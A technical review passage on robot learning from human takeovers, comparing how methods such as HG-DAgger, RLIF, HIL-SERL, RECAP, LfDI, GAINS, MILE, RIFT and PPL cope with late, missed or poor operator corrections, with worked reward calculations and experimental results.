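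The robot also learned from recordings of expert behaviour. For each simulated task, the researchers started the replay buffer with 10 or 50 recordings from expert datasets and set every reward to zero. Zero is the highest reward in this scheme, so the algorithm treated the recordings as faultless. The imitation methods trained on the same recordings, which makes the comparison fair, but some of the high scores may be due to the recordings. The simulated operators never reacted late, so the results cover poor judgement and random timing but not a consistent delay.

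The researchers also had real operators supervise a real arm, which learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in about 20 minutes and succeeded in all 20 test attempts. It unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts. Those attempts lasted at most five seconds, or 50 actions, so even the first action would get a penalty of at least 0.61 for a takeover at the end. In a longer task, the penalty on early actions would be weaker. But short attempts may not always protect against poor timing, since this scheme did badly in the USB test described earlier and the researchers suspected late takeovers.

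### When a rescue rewards the mistake

RLIF does not reward the robot for finishing the task. Systems that do have another problem, because the operator often finishes the task after taking over.

Suppose the operator in the example straightens the module and seats it with 30 actions, the last of which earns a reward of 1. That reward comes 49 steps after the crooked grip, so the grip has a discounted return of

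0.97⁴⁹ ≈ 0.22

If the operator had let the attempt fail, the same grip would have earned 0, so the difference comes entirely from what the operator did.

A good grip would still score higher than the crooked one, since the arm would finish sooner. But the crooked grip can outscore an imperfect alternative. Suppose a cautious grip takes the same 49 steps and works without help half the time, with no takeover when it fails. Its average return is 0.11, half that of the crooked grip, even though the crooked grip would always fail without help.

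A penalty for the takeover reduces this effect but may not remove it. Zhang and colleagues give a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 1 for the step before a takeover. With a discount factor of 0.97, the rescued crooked grip would have a value of about 1.69 (2.25 minus a discounted penalty of 0.56), and the cautious grip about 1.12. The penalty would have to be about 2 for the cautious grip to have the higher value. The right penalty depends on how long corrections take and how often the robot succeeds alone, and both change during training.

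How much the operator's rescue affects the critic's value estimates depends on the algorithm. A method that learns from the recorded outcome of each attempt includes the rescue's full effect. A bootstrapping critic estimates what would happen if the policy chose the next action, which in principle removes the operator's contribution. But because the operator took over at that point, the data may not show what the robot would have done by itself. The critic must extrapolate from similar examples, many of which are the operator's successful movements, so its estimate is likely to be too high.

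Consistent with this explanation, Zhang and colleagues noticed that robots in real-world training often went back to bad situations even after repeated corrections. They attribute this to critics that overestimated the value of those situations, and list the difference between the operator's actions and the policy's as one cause. They didn't test how much of the problem came from rescues.

Liu and colleagues had similar difficulties when they compared their method with one that trains a critic on recorded data. They set the rewards for that method at 1 for success, 0.25 for each step under the operator's control and −0.25 for each step in the pre-takeover window. The critic failed to learn useful values, which they attribute to every recorded attempt eventually succeeding. The rewards may also have contributed. With a discount factor of 0.97, a 15-step window subtracts about 3.06 points,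 and a 30-step correction afterwards adds about 3.16. A takeover could then score slightly higher than no takeover, even before counting the reward for success.

### When nobody takes over

A missed takeover also leaves a misleading record. Suppose the operator's attention wanders and the arm pushes the crooked module against the rim until time runs out. Expert Intervention Learning counts the whole attempt as good enough. Weighted cloning copies it along with the robot's other normal actions. RLIF gives every step a reward of 0, as it would in a perfect attempt. HG-DAgger is safer in this respect because it discards the robot's own steps, and a system with a task reward correctly records a failure.

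Missed failures harm RLIF the most because it searches for behaviour that avoids takeovers. Suppose an operator catches 90% of crooked grips but only 20% of grips that are slightly too high, and that both faults ruin the attempt. With the same two-second delay, the average penalty is about −0.50 for crooked grips and −0.11 for high ones. Training would move the arm from crooked grips to high ones, and the operator would notice fewer and fewer problems while the module still failed to seat. Nobody seems to have measured this effect with real operators, but it follows from the reward.

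The gap between the first mistake and the start of a fixed window has the same effect on a smaller scale. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* tested Expert Intervention Learning, with windows of 5 and 30 steps, on data in which human supervisors often took over late. The method did badly when the researchers marked everything outside the window as good, and also when they marked all 30 steps as bad, which suggests that the 30 steps included both good and bad actions. They finally marked only the steps outside the 30-step window as good.

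Even then, Expert Intervention Learning failed on the simulated highway. Every run ended in a crash or an illegal manoeuvre, compared with 85% of runs for HG-DAgger, and the car covered about a quarter of the distance. It also drove faster than with any other method. The researchers think the method learned to be too optimistic because it treated the steps before a late takeover as safe. Spencer and colleagues had reported that a badly chosen window gradually makes their method perform like HG-DAgger. The highway result was much worse than that, though the two methods performed about equally at a simulated intersection, and Expert Intervention Learning was slightly safer at a roundabout.

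Spencer and colleagues had also found that their method depends on an operator who steps in often enough. In a simulation, they varied how bad the car's behaviour had to be before the expert took over. The car learned best with a moderate threshold. A very strict expert put a lot of effort into corrections, and a very tolerant one gave the car almost nothing to learn from.

### How delay affects learning from the corrections

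A late takeover makes it hard to tell which action was to blame, and it also doesn't show how to avoid the danger, as when a safety driver brakes just before a collision. A method that only copies corrections doesn't have to guess which action was to blame, but it still can't learn from a late correction how to avoid the danger, which would be the most useful lesson.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* tests this on Humanoid, a simulated robot with a human-like body, by training HG-DAgger on three equal-sized datasets that differ in how late the takeovers came.

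| Average delay in the data | Reward | Termination score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4165 | 2.14 |
| Medium | 3714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3343 | 6.69 |

The reward fell by about 11% from low to medium delay and by about 20% from low to high, and terminations roughly tripled. The ranges of results across measurements overlap for neighbouring delay levels, but not for low and high delay. The datasets were the same size, so a shortage of data can't explain the fall.

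On the high-delay data, Expert Intervention Learning reached only 2433, well below HG-DAgger, so making a wrong guess about the moments before a takeover was worse than making none. The same paper proposes a method that uses the operator's rating of each delay, and this method did better than both.

A program stood in for the operator, because Humanoid is too hard for people to control. It took over when the robot's actions differed from its own by more than the error threshold described earlier, and the researchers raised that threshold to create longer delays. The program was never distracted, never missed a failure that passed its threshold and always corrected well. A person who takes over late because their attention has lapsed may do so less consistently and may also correct less well.

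The test also used little data, only 150 takeovers, because with more, all the methods came close to the expert's performance. In this task, at least, more corrections can make up for late ones. On a real robot, each extra correction takes the operator's time, and a late takeover may come after the module has broken.

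## What algorithms infer from the operator's actions after a takeover

After a takeover, the algorithm records the operator's actions, and its designers must decide how far to trust them. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that nearly a third of corrections left the robot further from its goal.

Suppose the operator takes over after the memory module jams and needs 30 steps to seat it. They push the knob too far at first, and for four steps the module scrapes sideways along the rim. Then they lift it, straighten it and lower it into the slot. Existing methods differ mostly in how they treat those four steps.

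### From copying to letting the reward decide

HG-DAgger trusts all 30 steps equally. After each round of training, it adds this set to everything recorded so far:

D_new = {(o, a_human) for every step in which the human has control}

Each correction pairs what the policy observes, o, with what the operator did, a_human. These pairs are added to the existing data, and behaviour cloning on the combined set produces the next policy. Kelly and colleagues started with 10,000 recorded human actions and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On a real car steering around simulated obstacles, their policy had no collisions and never left the road, while a policy trained only on ordinary demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. They warn that they had too little test data to be sure of the difference. Driving also suits a method that copies people, because most adults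 have far more practice with a steering wheel than with a SpaceMouse.

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* gives corrections extra weight. Its method, intervention-weighted regression, trains on recordings that mix the robot's steps with the operator's, and it uses the timing of takeovers to decide how much each step i counts:

loss = sum of w_i × (error in copying step i)

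Without extra weight on the operator's corrections, the few steps that get the robot through a bottleneck could have little influence on training next to hundreds of easy ones. The weight helps if the corrections are good, but if they are poor, it makes the policy copy their faults more strongly.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses a method called RECAP, which also copies corrections but attaches a label to each action. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, apply it to a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A separate value function V estimates the number of steps left until success, as a negative number, and every step costs one point. The advantage of an action is

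A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(N steps later) − V(now)

If A is above a threshold, the action gets the label "positive", and otherwise "negative". The model then trains on all the actions by minimising

−log π(a | o) − α · log π(a | label, o)

where α sets the balance between learning with and without the label. When the robot works by itself, the researchers give the model the label "positive" to get its better behaviour.

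RECAP labels all corrections positive without applying this test. Suppose the task is 60 steps from success at the takeover, and the operator drops the module, leaving it 75 steps from success 20 steps later. The advantage is −20 − 75 + 60, or −35. If the robot had done the same thing, RECAP would almost certainly have labeled its actions negative. The researchers call their rule reasonable if human experts always correct well, but later in the paper they write that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections, and that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot explore. They seem to have adopted the rule because it was useful in practice, without fully believing the assumption behind it.

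RECAP more than doubled the number of completions per hour on some of the hardest tasks, and one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. These results are weak evidence for the labelling rule, because the gains come from the whole method, including a model already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

Proxy Value Propagation relies on the operator about as much, but through the critic. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gives the operator's actions a high value and the robot actions they overrode a low one. With no task reward, the critic spreads these values to the robot's other steps by bootstrapping alone, and the policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. With labels of +1 and −1, each scraping step would get +1 and the robot's own choice in the same state would get −1.

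The assumption that the operator's action is better than the robot's is often doubtful. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that, when actions are compared one at a time, the robot's was better in roughly a third to a half of corrections.

HIL-SERL trusts the correction least. Its critic minimises the same loss for the operator's steps as for the robot's:

(Q(s, a) − (r + γ Q(s′, a′)))²

The policy learns to choose actions with high Q-values, and neither loss rewards it for resembling the operator. HIL-SERL favours corrections only by training on them more often. Luo and colleagues keep 20 to 30 demonstrations in one buffer and the robot's experience in another, store corrections in both, and draw half of each training batch from each buffer.

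Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 demonstration steps and 3,000 correction steps, and the other buffer holds 30,000 steps including the same corrections. Corrections then make up 60% of the half of each batch drawn from the demonstration buffer and 10% of the other half, or 35% overall, although they are only about 9% of the recorded steps. The algorithm trains on each correction step seven times as often as on each of the robot's own steps. But the critic can still learn that scraping along the rim wastes time, as long as the data include the robot or the operator doing something better in a similar state.

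### How copied mistakes build up

A policy that copies corrections can get worse as it collects more of them. Suppose it has to hang a loop on a hook and starts with 20 good examples that aim straight at it. A misleading camera angle makes the operator aim 5 mm too far left in every correction. With a squared-error loss, behaviour cloning pulls the policy towards the average of the recorded actions, so after n corrections it aims

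5n / (20 + n) mm

too far left. The error is 1 mm after five corrections and 2.5 mm after 20. If the hook tolerates an error of 2 mm, the policy starts to miss after the 14th correction. If each correction counts five times as much as a demonstration, it starts to miss after the third. A policy that misses more often also needs more corrections, and these add more of the same error. Slips in random directions do less harm because they tend to cancel out.

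In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, HG-DAgger generally learned faster than the reinforcement-learning methods for the first ten minutes. But when they trained a robot arm to hang a Chinese knot, HG-DAgger's success rate later dropped to 40% as suboptimal corrections accumulated. Their own method, SiLRI, relies less on the operator where people act inconsistently, and it held steady at 100% on the same task after an hour.

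The 40% figure is a moving average over ten training attempts, so a single attempt shifts it by 10 points. In a separate test after training, the HG-DAgger policy hung the knot in 8 of 15 attempts, or 53%. The two results are compatible, and both are far below SiLRI's 15 out of 15. The researchers didn't vary the quality of the corrections in this task, so their explanation for the decline is an interpretation. The task of closing a bin lid gives it some support, because a version of SiLRI with a fixed imitation weight also learned quickly there and then got worse as more suboptimal corrections came in.

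Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of operator quality more directly, using the skilled and unskilled operators who pushed the T-shaped block. After an hour of training, HG-DAgger succeeded in 63% of attempts on average, and the lower end of its confidence band was 40%. SiLRI's success rate held steady at about 74%.

That band comes from only two training runs, one with each operator. If it shows one standard error on either side of the average, the two HG-DAgger runs ended at 40% and 86%. If it is a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors, they ended at about 51% and 75%. Either way, the gap may not come entirely from skill, because two runs with the same operator can also end far apart. The experiment would need several runs per operator to separate skill from this variation between runs. The gap is still consistent with the idea that a policy that copies people depends heavily on who they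 are.

Teegavarapu and colleagues controlled quality more closely by using partly trained policies as the correctors. They sorted these policies into four tiers by how often they completed the task: 42 to 58% of the time in the lowest tier, 60 to 80% in the next, 68 to 94% in the third, and 100% in the top tier. They ran each learning method three times on each of three simulated tasks. With perfect correctors, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. As the correctors got worse, their own method, Q-OIL, lost the least performance, and the others fell further behind.

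This is good evidence that imitation needs a nearly perfect corrector, but a typical person's tier is less clear. A program that fails half the time may drop the object or freeze, and a policy that copies it may learn to drop things. A person usually finishes the task but takes a slow or roundabout route, so a policy that copies a person may become slow. The program's success rate is also measured over whole attempts, and a corrector that does well from a normal starting position may do badly when the robot is already stuck.

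### The first moments after a takeover

The beginning of a correction may be its least reliable part, since the operator has only just switched from watching the robot to controlling it. Amin and colleagues call taking over a disruptive event.

Kelly and colleagues describe a related problem in the older DAgger method, which randomly chooses at every step whether the human or the policy controls the car. People steer by feeling how the car responds. When some of their movements have no effect, they experience this as lag and may overcorrect. In the experiment, the human's chance of being in control at each step started at 85% and fell to about 44% by the fifth round. DAgger's performance became unstable in the later rounds, and the researchers suspect that the lag had made the human's steering worse.

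HG-DAgger removes this kind of lag by giving the operator uninterrupted control. The operator still needs a moment to get used to the robot's movement, though, and the algorithm records every step from the instant of takeover. If adjusting takes half a second and the robot acts ten times a second, the first five steps are unreliable, which is a sixth of a 30-step correction and half of a ten-step one. The arms that Amin and colleagues used receive 50 commands a second, so the same half second would produce 25 clumsy actions labeled "positive".

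The first steps after a takeover matter more than their number suggests, because they come from the states in which the robot was failing. Once the operator has the module straight above the slot, they are mostly showing the robot what it can already do. Discarding the first half second would remove the clumsiest actions, but it could also remove the only examples of how to get out of a jam. With HIL-SERL, designers can keep these steps because its critic can learn that they were poor, though only after it has seen a better way out of the same position.

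### When to hand back control

In HG-DAgger, the operator gives back control once they judge that the robot is safe, and when they do so also affects what the robot learns. Suppose the operator spends 12 of the example's 30 steps freeing and straightening the module and the other 18 lowering it. If they give back control after the first 12, every copied step shows how to get out of the jam. If they finish the job, 60% of the copied steps show a descent that the robot may already know.

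Luo and colleagues give a different reason for returning control early. They advise operators against repeated long corrections that end in success, because these make the critic overestimate the value of the states involved and training can become unstable, especially at the start. In their experience, the policy improves faster when the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets the robot explore. Their own operators did make long corrections early on, when the policy was poor, and shorter ones later.

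If the operator hands back control too early, the robot may jam again, and each new takeover begins with another awkward adjustment. With the half-second adjustment described above, the first five steps of each correction are unreliable, so three ten-step corrections contain 15 unreliable steps, while one 30-step correction contains five.

The operator also can't tell by looking whether the policy knows how to continue from the position they leave it in. Kelly and colleagues developed a measure that could help. They train several copies of the policy and use the disagreement between their outputs as a sign of doubt. The system records the doubt at each takeover and treats states as safe if their doubt is below the average for the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, a car that started in states below this threshold collided about 12 times less often per metre, and left the road 20 times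 less often, than one that started above it.

The measure is meant for finished policies, to decide when a more cautious controller should take over. An interface could also show it to the operator before they hand back control. But the threshold depends on the operator's timing. If the operator takes over late, doubt is recorded when the car is already in serious danger. If doubt grows as the situation worsens, the threshold will then be too high and some dangerous states will count as safe.

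### HIL-SERL's own results

HIL-SERL shows that a robot can gain a lot from corrections even when the algorithm doesn't assume they are good. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, its policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of 12 tasks. Training took between one and two and a half hours per task, except for a timing belt task that took six. On ten of the tasks, HG-DAgger policies trained with the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections succeeded 54% of the time on average.

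On the memory-module task, HG-DAgger seated the module in 29% of attempts and took 8.3 seconds, compared with 100% and 4.8 seconds for HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL would be expected to be faster because its discount factor rewards finishing sooner, while training a policy to copy people does not reward it for working faster than they do.

The corrections were still essential for some tasks. When about ten times as many demonstrations replaced them, success fell to 48% on the memory-module task and to zero on the assembly of a car dashboard. Flipping an object in a pan worked perfectly without corrections. This suggests that a correction can be very useful even if the robot doesn't copy it, because it takes the robot to parts of the task it would rarely reach by itself, where it can then practise.

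A perfect score in 100 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The researchers say that they varied the starting conditions only modestly and didn't test the policies in unstructured surroundings. They carried out many of the experiments themselves, so the people making the corrections may have known the system much better than a new operator would.

### Why later papers find it slow

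Other teams have had much weaker results with HIL-SERL. The table shows how many of 15 test attempts succeeded in four of Zhao and colleagues' tasks. The workspace is the volume in which the robot's gripper could move.

| Task | Workspace | Robot controls gripper | Training time | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin lid | 8.8 litres | no | 40 min | 14 | 14 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 10.9 litres | no | 60 min | 8 | 4 |
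| Picking up a spoon | 2.3 litres | yes | 60 min | 13 | 7 |
| Hanging a Chinese knot | 21.9 litres | yes | 65 min | 8 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues were surprised that HG-DAgger did so well, and they attribute its performance to the size of the workspace. Their tasks involved moving an object up to 30 cm in each direction with no limits on rotation, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work. A cube with 30 cm sides has 27 times the volume of one with 10 cm sides. A robot that learns from its own attempts has to search much more of this space to find the reward than one that copies the operator, which goes almost straight there.

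This explanation fits the knot task but not the spoon task. The spoon task had the smallest workspace of the four, yet HIL-SERL succeeded only about half as often as HG-DAgger. In both tasks the robot had to learn when to close its gripper as well as where to move, which may have slowed learning as much as the extra space did.

Training time is probably another reason. Zhao and colleagues stopped after 40 to 65 minutes, but Luo and colleagues had needed 90 minutes for the memory module and longer for some other tasks. Teegavarapu and colleagues, with real people making the corrections, gave each method 8,000 steps on one simulated task and 12,000 on another (about 20 minutes of movement at roughly ten actions a second). HIL-SERL learned neither task. On one of their real-robot tasks, the methods they compared needed longer training to achieve any real success.

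Short training budgets are a fair test of how quickly a method learns, which matters a great deal because an operator has to be present throughout, but a poor test of how good the policy eventually becomes. The comparisons also depend on choices that each team made for its own robot. *ReF-HIL* (2026) adapted the public versions of HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and SiLRI to a different arm for its tests on five tasks, and such adaptations can favour one method over another.

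Copying the operator also looks better in tests where nothing unexpected happens. When Zhao and colleagues moved the bin just as the gripper approached the lid, HG-DAgger's successes fell from 14 out of 15 to 1, and HIL-SERL's fell from 14 to 5. Luo and colleagues forced the gripper open during some of their tasks, and the HIL-SERL policies often picked the object up again and carried on. The researchers attribute this recovery to the robot's own practice during training, where it had experienced what happens after a bad grip.

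## Learning methods that allow for mistimed takeovers

HIL-SERL tolerates poor corrections because it evaluates them with a task reward, but it doesn't learn directly from when the operator chose to take over. Methods that do learn from this timing have to allow for takeovers that are late, irregularly timed or missing. One way is to ask the operator how late each takeover was.

### Grading each takeover

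*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* presents Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), which uses the grades that operators give their own takeovers, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 when it was too late to save the robot. LfDI treats the grade as the operator's tolerance for error, so a takeover implies that the robot's recent errors added up to more than the grade, and the absence of a takeover implies that they added up to less.

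The algorithm turns this into comparisons between segments, which are short stretches of consecutive steps. It ranks segment i, which ended in a takeover, as worse than segment j, which had none, only if

grade of i ≥ grade of j

Each silent segment is assigned the tolerance grade of the attempt it came from. A takeover at grade 3 therefore ranks as worse than any silent segment at grades 1 to 3, but a takeover at grade 1 ranks as worse than silent segments at grade 1 only. Silence from a distracted operator is weaker evidence that the robot performed well, because a lot may have gone wrong without the operator reacting.

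The next step is to learn a cost c(s, a) for each action in each state. If C_i and C_j are the costs added up over the two segments, the predicted probability that segment i is the worse one is

P(i worse than j) = e^C_i / (e^C_i + e^C_j)

With totals of 3 and 1, for example, the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the costs until these predictions agree with the rankings.

In the memory-module example, the crooked grip came 20 steps before the takeover, so a 30-step segment contains ten sound actions, the grip and 19 actions after it. The sound actions also appear in many silent segments, so raising their cost raises the totals for both kinds of segment and doesn't help the ranking. The grip and the crooked approach appear mostly before takeovers, so training raises their cost instead. A fixed window can't separate them from the sound actions, because it gives every step inside it the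 same label.

The rankings can't separate the grip from the pushes that always follow it, however, since any division of the cost between them gives the same total. This matters because LfDI doesn't use bootstrapping to carry blame backwards. It trains the policy π by minimising

c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖²

plus a term that keeps the network's weights small. The first part applies in every state, and the second copies the operator's action a* where there is one. If most of the cost lands on the pushes, the arm learns to push less but not to grip straight.

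LfDI also needs to learn cost from the operator's actions. It adds a random shift to each action and trains the cost function to return the size of the shift, so the operator's own action has zero cost and actions further from it have a higher cost. Without this step, 99% of test runs on the simulated highway ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. The step assumes that the operator acted correctly, so LfDI still depends on good corrections even though it was designed for late takeovers.

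The full method did much better on the highway, where real people supervised the training.

| Training method | Runs that ended early | Average distance (simulator units) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 100% | 130 |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 510 |
| People comparing pairs of recorded segments | 83% | 513 |
| LfDI with the planned grades | 58% | 706 |
| LfDI with the operators' own grades | 34% | 928 |

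LfDI had an advantage in these tests because it also learned from driving that nobody supervised, in which every early ending automatically got grade 4. Without that data, 50% of its runs ended early, a fairer figure to compare with HG-DAgger's 85%.

LfDI's advantage over HG-DAgger was smaller at the roundabout and the intersection. At the roundabout, 24% of LfDI runs ended early, compared with 36% for HG-DAgger. At the intersection, the rates were 40% and 45%, each with a standard deviation of about four points, and the two methods completed the task equally often. Other cars sometimes crashed and blocked the intersection, which limited how well any method could do there.

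### The burden of grading

The highway data contained more than 2,200 takeovers. At five seconds each, grading them would take about three hours. The scale has only four grades to keep the work light, and operators can do the grading after all the data have been collected. But an operator would probably need a recording to judge a takeover from an hour earlier.

The 58% result suggests that a team could skip the grading. The labels that the researchers call noisy are the targets they gave the supervisor for each attempt, used in place of the grades the supervisor reported. LfDI therefore beat HG-DAgger without any grading, although part of the lead may come from the unsupervised driving. A team that doesn't set such targets would need another rough estimate, perhaps based on how long the operator had been working.

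A more serious weakness is that operators can grade only the errors they noticed. If the operator did not see the crooked grip, they may remember taking over promptly when the module jammed and give the takeover grade 1, although the true delay was two seconds. The uncorrected approach before the jam would then count as evidence of good behaviour under close supervision.

### Learning the spread of outcomes

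Zhang and colleagues base their method, GAINS, on a replay test they ran, in which operators marked the same failure at different moments. If timing varies this much, the same action in the same state can lead to a takeover penalty in one attempt and none in the next. An ordinary critic learns the average of these outcomes, whereas GAINS learns their distribution, without estimating how late each takeover was.

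It trains two critics, each of which gives 25 estimates for an action instead of one. Each estimate is a quantile of the return, the total discounted reward that follows the action. For instance, a tenth of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile. To learn this quantile, the algorithm penalises overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates.

Before bootstrapping, the algorithm pools the 50 estimates for the next step, sorts them and drops the highest few. The rest become the targets:

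r + γ × (each remaining estimate for the next step)

Dropping the top estimates is meant to stop the critics from overrating situations in which the robot keeps failing.

During training, the policy proposes several candidate actions, and the robot carries out the one with the highest average return over its lower quantiles, which represent its worst outcomes. Suppose a hard push on the module returns 8 half the time and leads to a takeover and a return of 2 the other half, while a gentle push always returns 4.5. The hard push has the higher overall average, 5, but it averages 2 over the worst half of its outcomes, so GAINS would choose the gentle push.

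The result depends on what share of outcomes counts as the lower ones. Over the worst 70%, the hard push scores 3.7 and still loses, but over the worst 90% it scores 4.7 and wins. In the researchers' tests, a 90% cutoff slowed learning on a cube-lifting task and kept success below 80% on a box-arranging task. A 10% cutoff was too cautious and also slowed learning on the cube task. The researchers used 50% on two simulated tasks and 70% on the other two, so the setting needs some tuning.

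### How far the GAINS results go

Zhang and colleagues built four simulated tasks: lifting a cube, opening a cabinet, arranging boxes and straightening a rope. GAINS clearly beat the other methods on the box and rope tasks. It reached 94% success with the boxes, with a reported lead of 44% over RLIF and 67% over HIL-SERL (presumably percentage points). On the cube and cabinet tasks, it only matched AWAC, which learned faster. AWAC copies recorded actions more strongly when a critic rates them highly. When the researchers disturbed the robot's movements after training, GAINS recovered in 80.3% of attempts on average.

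In these simulations, people decided when to take over, but trained policies supplied the corrections. This makes the comparison repeatable and isolates timing, which the researchers wanted to study. It also leaves out the clumsy first moments of a real correction.

On the box and rope tasks, where GAINS had its clear lead, the researchers had trained the correcting policies with GAINS itself, because the standard algorithm they used for the other two tasks learned slowly and unreliably on these. Every method received corrections from the same policies, but a policy trained with GAINS may visit states and choose actions that are easy for GAINS's critics to learn from. Repeating the two tasks with correctors trained another way, or with people, would show how much this matters.

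The tests in which the researchers removed one part of GAINS at a time, all on the box task, raise another question.

| Change to GAINS | Effect on success | Effect on safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Choose actions without looking at the worst outcomes | 13.4% lower | about 28 more during training |
| Learn a single average instead of a spread | clearly lower | not the main effect |
| Use the usual limit on large learning errors | 30.7% lower | fewer |

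The last change, which has little to do with takeovers, raised the limit on how much very large errors can influence learning. Learning algorithms often have such a limit, usually set to 1. Zhang and colleagues set it to 10 to match their reward for success, because otherwise the critics learned too slowly from the rare successes. So a good part of the improvement on this task came from handling a large, rare reward well.

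The GAINS experiments also never varied how inconsistent the takeovers were, so the results can't show that GAINS's lead grows as timing gets worse. On the two real robots, where people also made the corrections, GAINS finished its tasks faster than the average of 20 human demonstrations. The reported success rates cover only the latest ten training attempts.

The spread of outcomes can't reveal an error that is the same every time. If an operator always takes over exactly two seconds late, the outcomes are consistent, but the penalty always falls in the wrong place. GAINS still has the task reward to correct this error, because a crooked grip succeeds less often.

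### Modelling the decision to take over

MILE, the method of Korkmaz and Bıyık, builds a model of the operator's decision. In the model, a person takes over if their own action would be better than what they expect the robot to do, by enough to be worth the trouble:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a′) − c)

Here a is the action the operator would take, a′ stands for the actions they expect from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ turns the result into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The expected actions come from the operator's mental model of the robot, because a person has to decide before seeing what the robot does next. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example that people would be more likely to stop a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar than one moving towards a plastic jar.

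MILE doesn't need a reward or a critic to apply this formula. It assumes that the operator chooses actions with higher Q-values exponentially more often, so a difference between two Q-values equals

ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s)

where π_h gives the probability that the operator would choose each action. Suppose the module has jammed, and the operator would lift it with probability 0.6 and push again with probability 0.03. If they expect another push and c is 2, the difference is 3.0 and the chance of a takeover is 84%. If they expect the robot to back off gently, which they would do themselves with probability 0.4, the chance is about 6%.

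Two neural networks learn from the record. One represents the operator's expectations of the robot, and the other is the robot's policy, which replaces π_h in the formula. Half of the training loss measures how well the two networks together predict when takeovers happened and when they didn't, and the other half how well the policy predicts the operator's corrections. After training, the robot uses only the policy.

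Silence therefore means less here than in Expert Intervention Learning. It suggests only that the expected action was not bad enough to justify the effort of stepping in. With c at 2, a takeover becomes more likely than not only when the operator considers that action about seven times less likely than their own. An awkward control device should raise c and make silence weaker evidence of approval. However, Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand for each task and didn't measure anyone's effort.

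### Evidence for MILE, and its blind spot

In simulation, MILE matched or outperformed five other methods on four tasks after a single round of 15 attempts. But the simulated operators used MILE's own formula to decide when to take over. The results therefore show that the method can learn from people who behave as it assumes, but they are little evidence of how well it learns from people who don't.

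The tests with real people are more informative. Korkmaz and Bıyık trained a robot arm to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole, with a person taking over through a game controller. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts, while the imitation methods barely improved. Ten other people then supervised the same task to test how well the model predicted their takeovers. They were in control about 30 to 40% of the time, so always predicting that the person would not be in control would be right 60 to 70% of the time. MILE's predictions were more accurate than that, and more accurate than those of a neural network trained only to predict takeovers.

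However, the model uses only the present state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people step in when progress stalls, which also suggests that operators respond to more than the present state. If the operator watches the crooked module for two seconds before acting, MILE records about 20 decisions not to intervene.

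With two networks, that silence can mean either that the robot's actions were acceptable or that the operator expected better ones. The second explanation would be correct if the operator trusted the arm to straighten the module, and it wouldn't teach the policy to repeat the mistake. But the record doesn't show which explanation is right. Korkmaz and Bıyık also assume that people predict the robot accurately, and they warmed up the network for the operator's expectations with three attempts that every participant had watched. As the robot improves during training, people's expectations may lag behind.

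### When avoiding takeovers isn't enough

Zhang and colleagues noticed another problem when they ran RLIF in its original form, which has no reward for success. On the cabinet task, it kept up for about 3,000 steps and then rapidly got worse, because it was learning only to avoid takeovers.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) explains why this happens. If an operator objects to every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all takeovers. If the operator objects only to dangerous actions, many policies avoid takeovers, including useless ones. In the paper's simulated moon landing, the supervisor stopped the craft when it descended too fast near the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away from the ground. Late and missed takeovers make the problem worse because they rule out less of the bad behaviour.

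Their method, RIFT, begins with an earlier policy π₀, usually one trained on demonstrations, and changes it only as far as the takeovers require. At each step it maximises

−(chance of a takeover) − ω × (difference between π and π₀)

where ω sets how closely the new policy must stay to the old one. The craft then learned to land, because the old policy already contained some information about landing. Values of ω within a range of 10 to 100 times gave nearly the best results, so the setting doesn't need much tuning.

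In another test, delaying every takeover by a fixed number of steps lowered RLIF's performance, while RIFT's held up even though RIFT was never told the length of the delay. RIFT also coped with supervisors who sometimes stepped in needlessly or missed a bad action at random. RIFT depends on the old policy it starts from, as a further experiment confirms. A starting policy trained only to avoid takeovers succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed it. All the supervisors were programs, so the tests don't include the long, irregular delays that people produce.

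### Learning from failures that haven't happened yet

Another approach is to have the operator take over before the error. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (PPL; Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the operator of a simulated car sees its predicted path for the next second and takes over if the path leads to a crash. The drawback is that the car never enters the dangerous states, so the operator never shows what to do in them.

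PPL fills this gap with the prediction. It assumes that the operator would prefer their correction a_h to the car's action a_n in each of the next L predicted states as well as in the present one. For each of those states, training reduces the loss

−log σ(β log π(a_h | s) − β log π(a_n | s))

where σ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the preference counts. This makes the operator's action more likely and the car's action less likely. PPL also copies the correction in the state where the operator made it.

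With real people supervising, PPL succeeded in 76% of test drives after 10,000 steps, of which people drove 2,900. Proxy Value Propagation reached 46% with 4,900 human steps, and Expert Intervention Learning reached 1% with 6,900. In a separate test, the operator was a program that followed the same takeover rule throughout. PPL succeeded 81% of the time there, and a version that only copied corrections succeeded 42% of the time, so PPL's lead doesn't come only from earlier takeovers.

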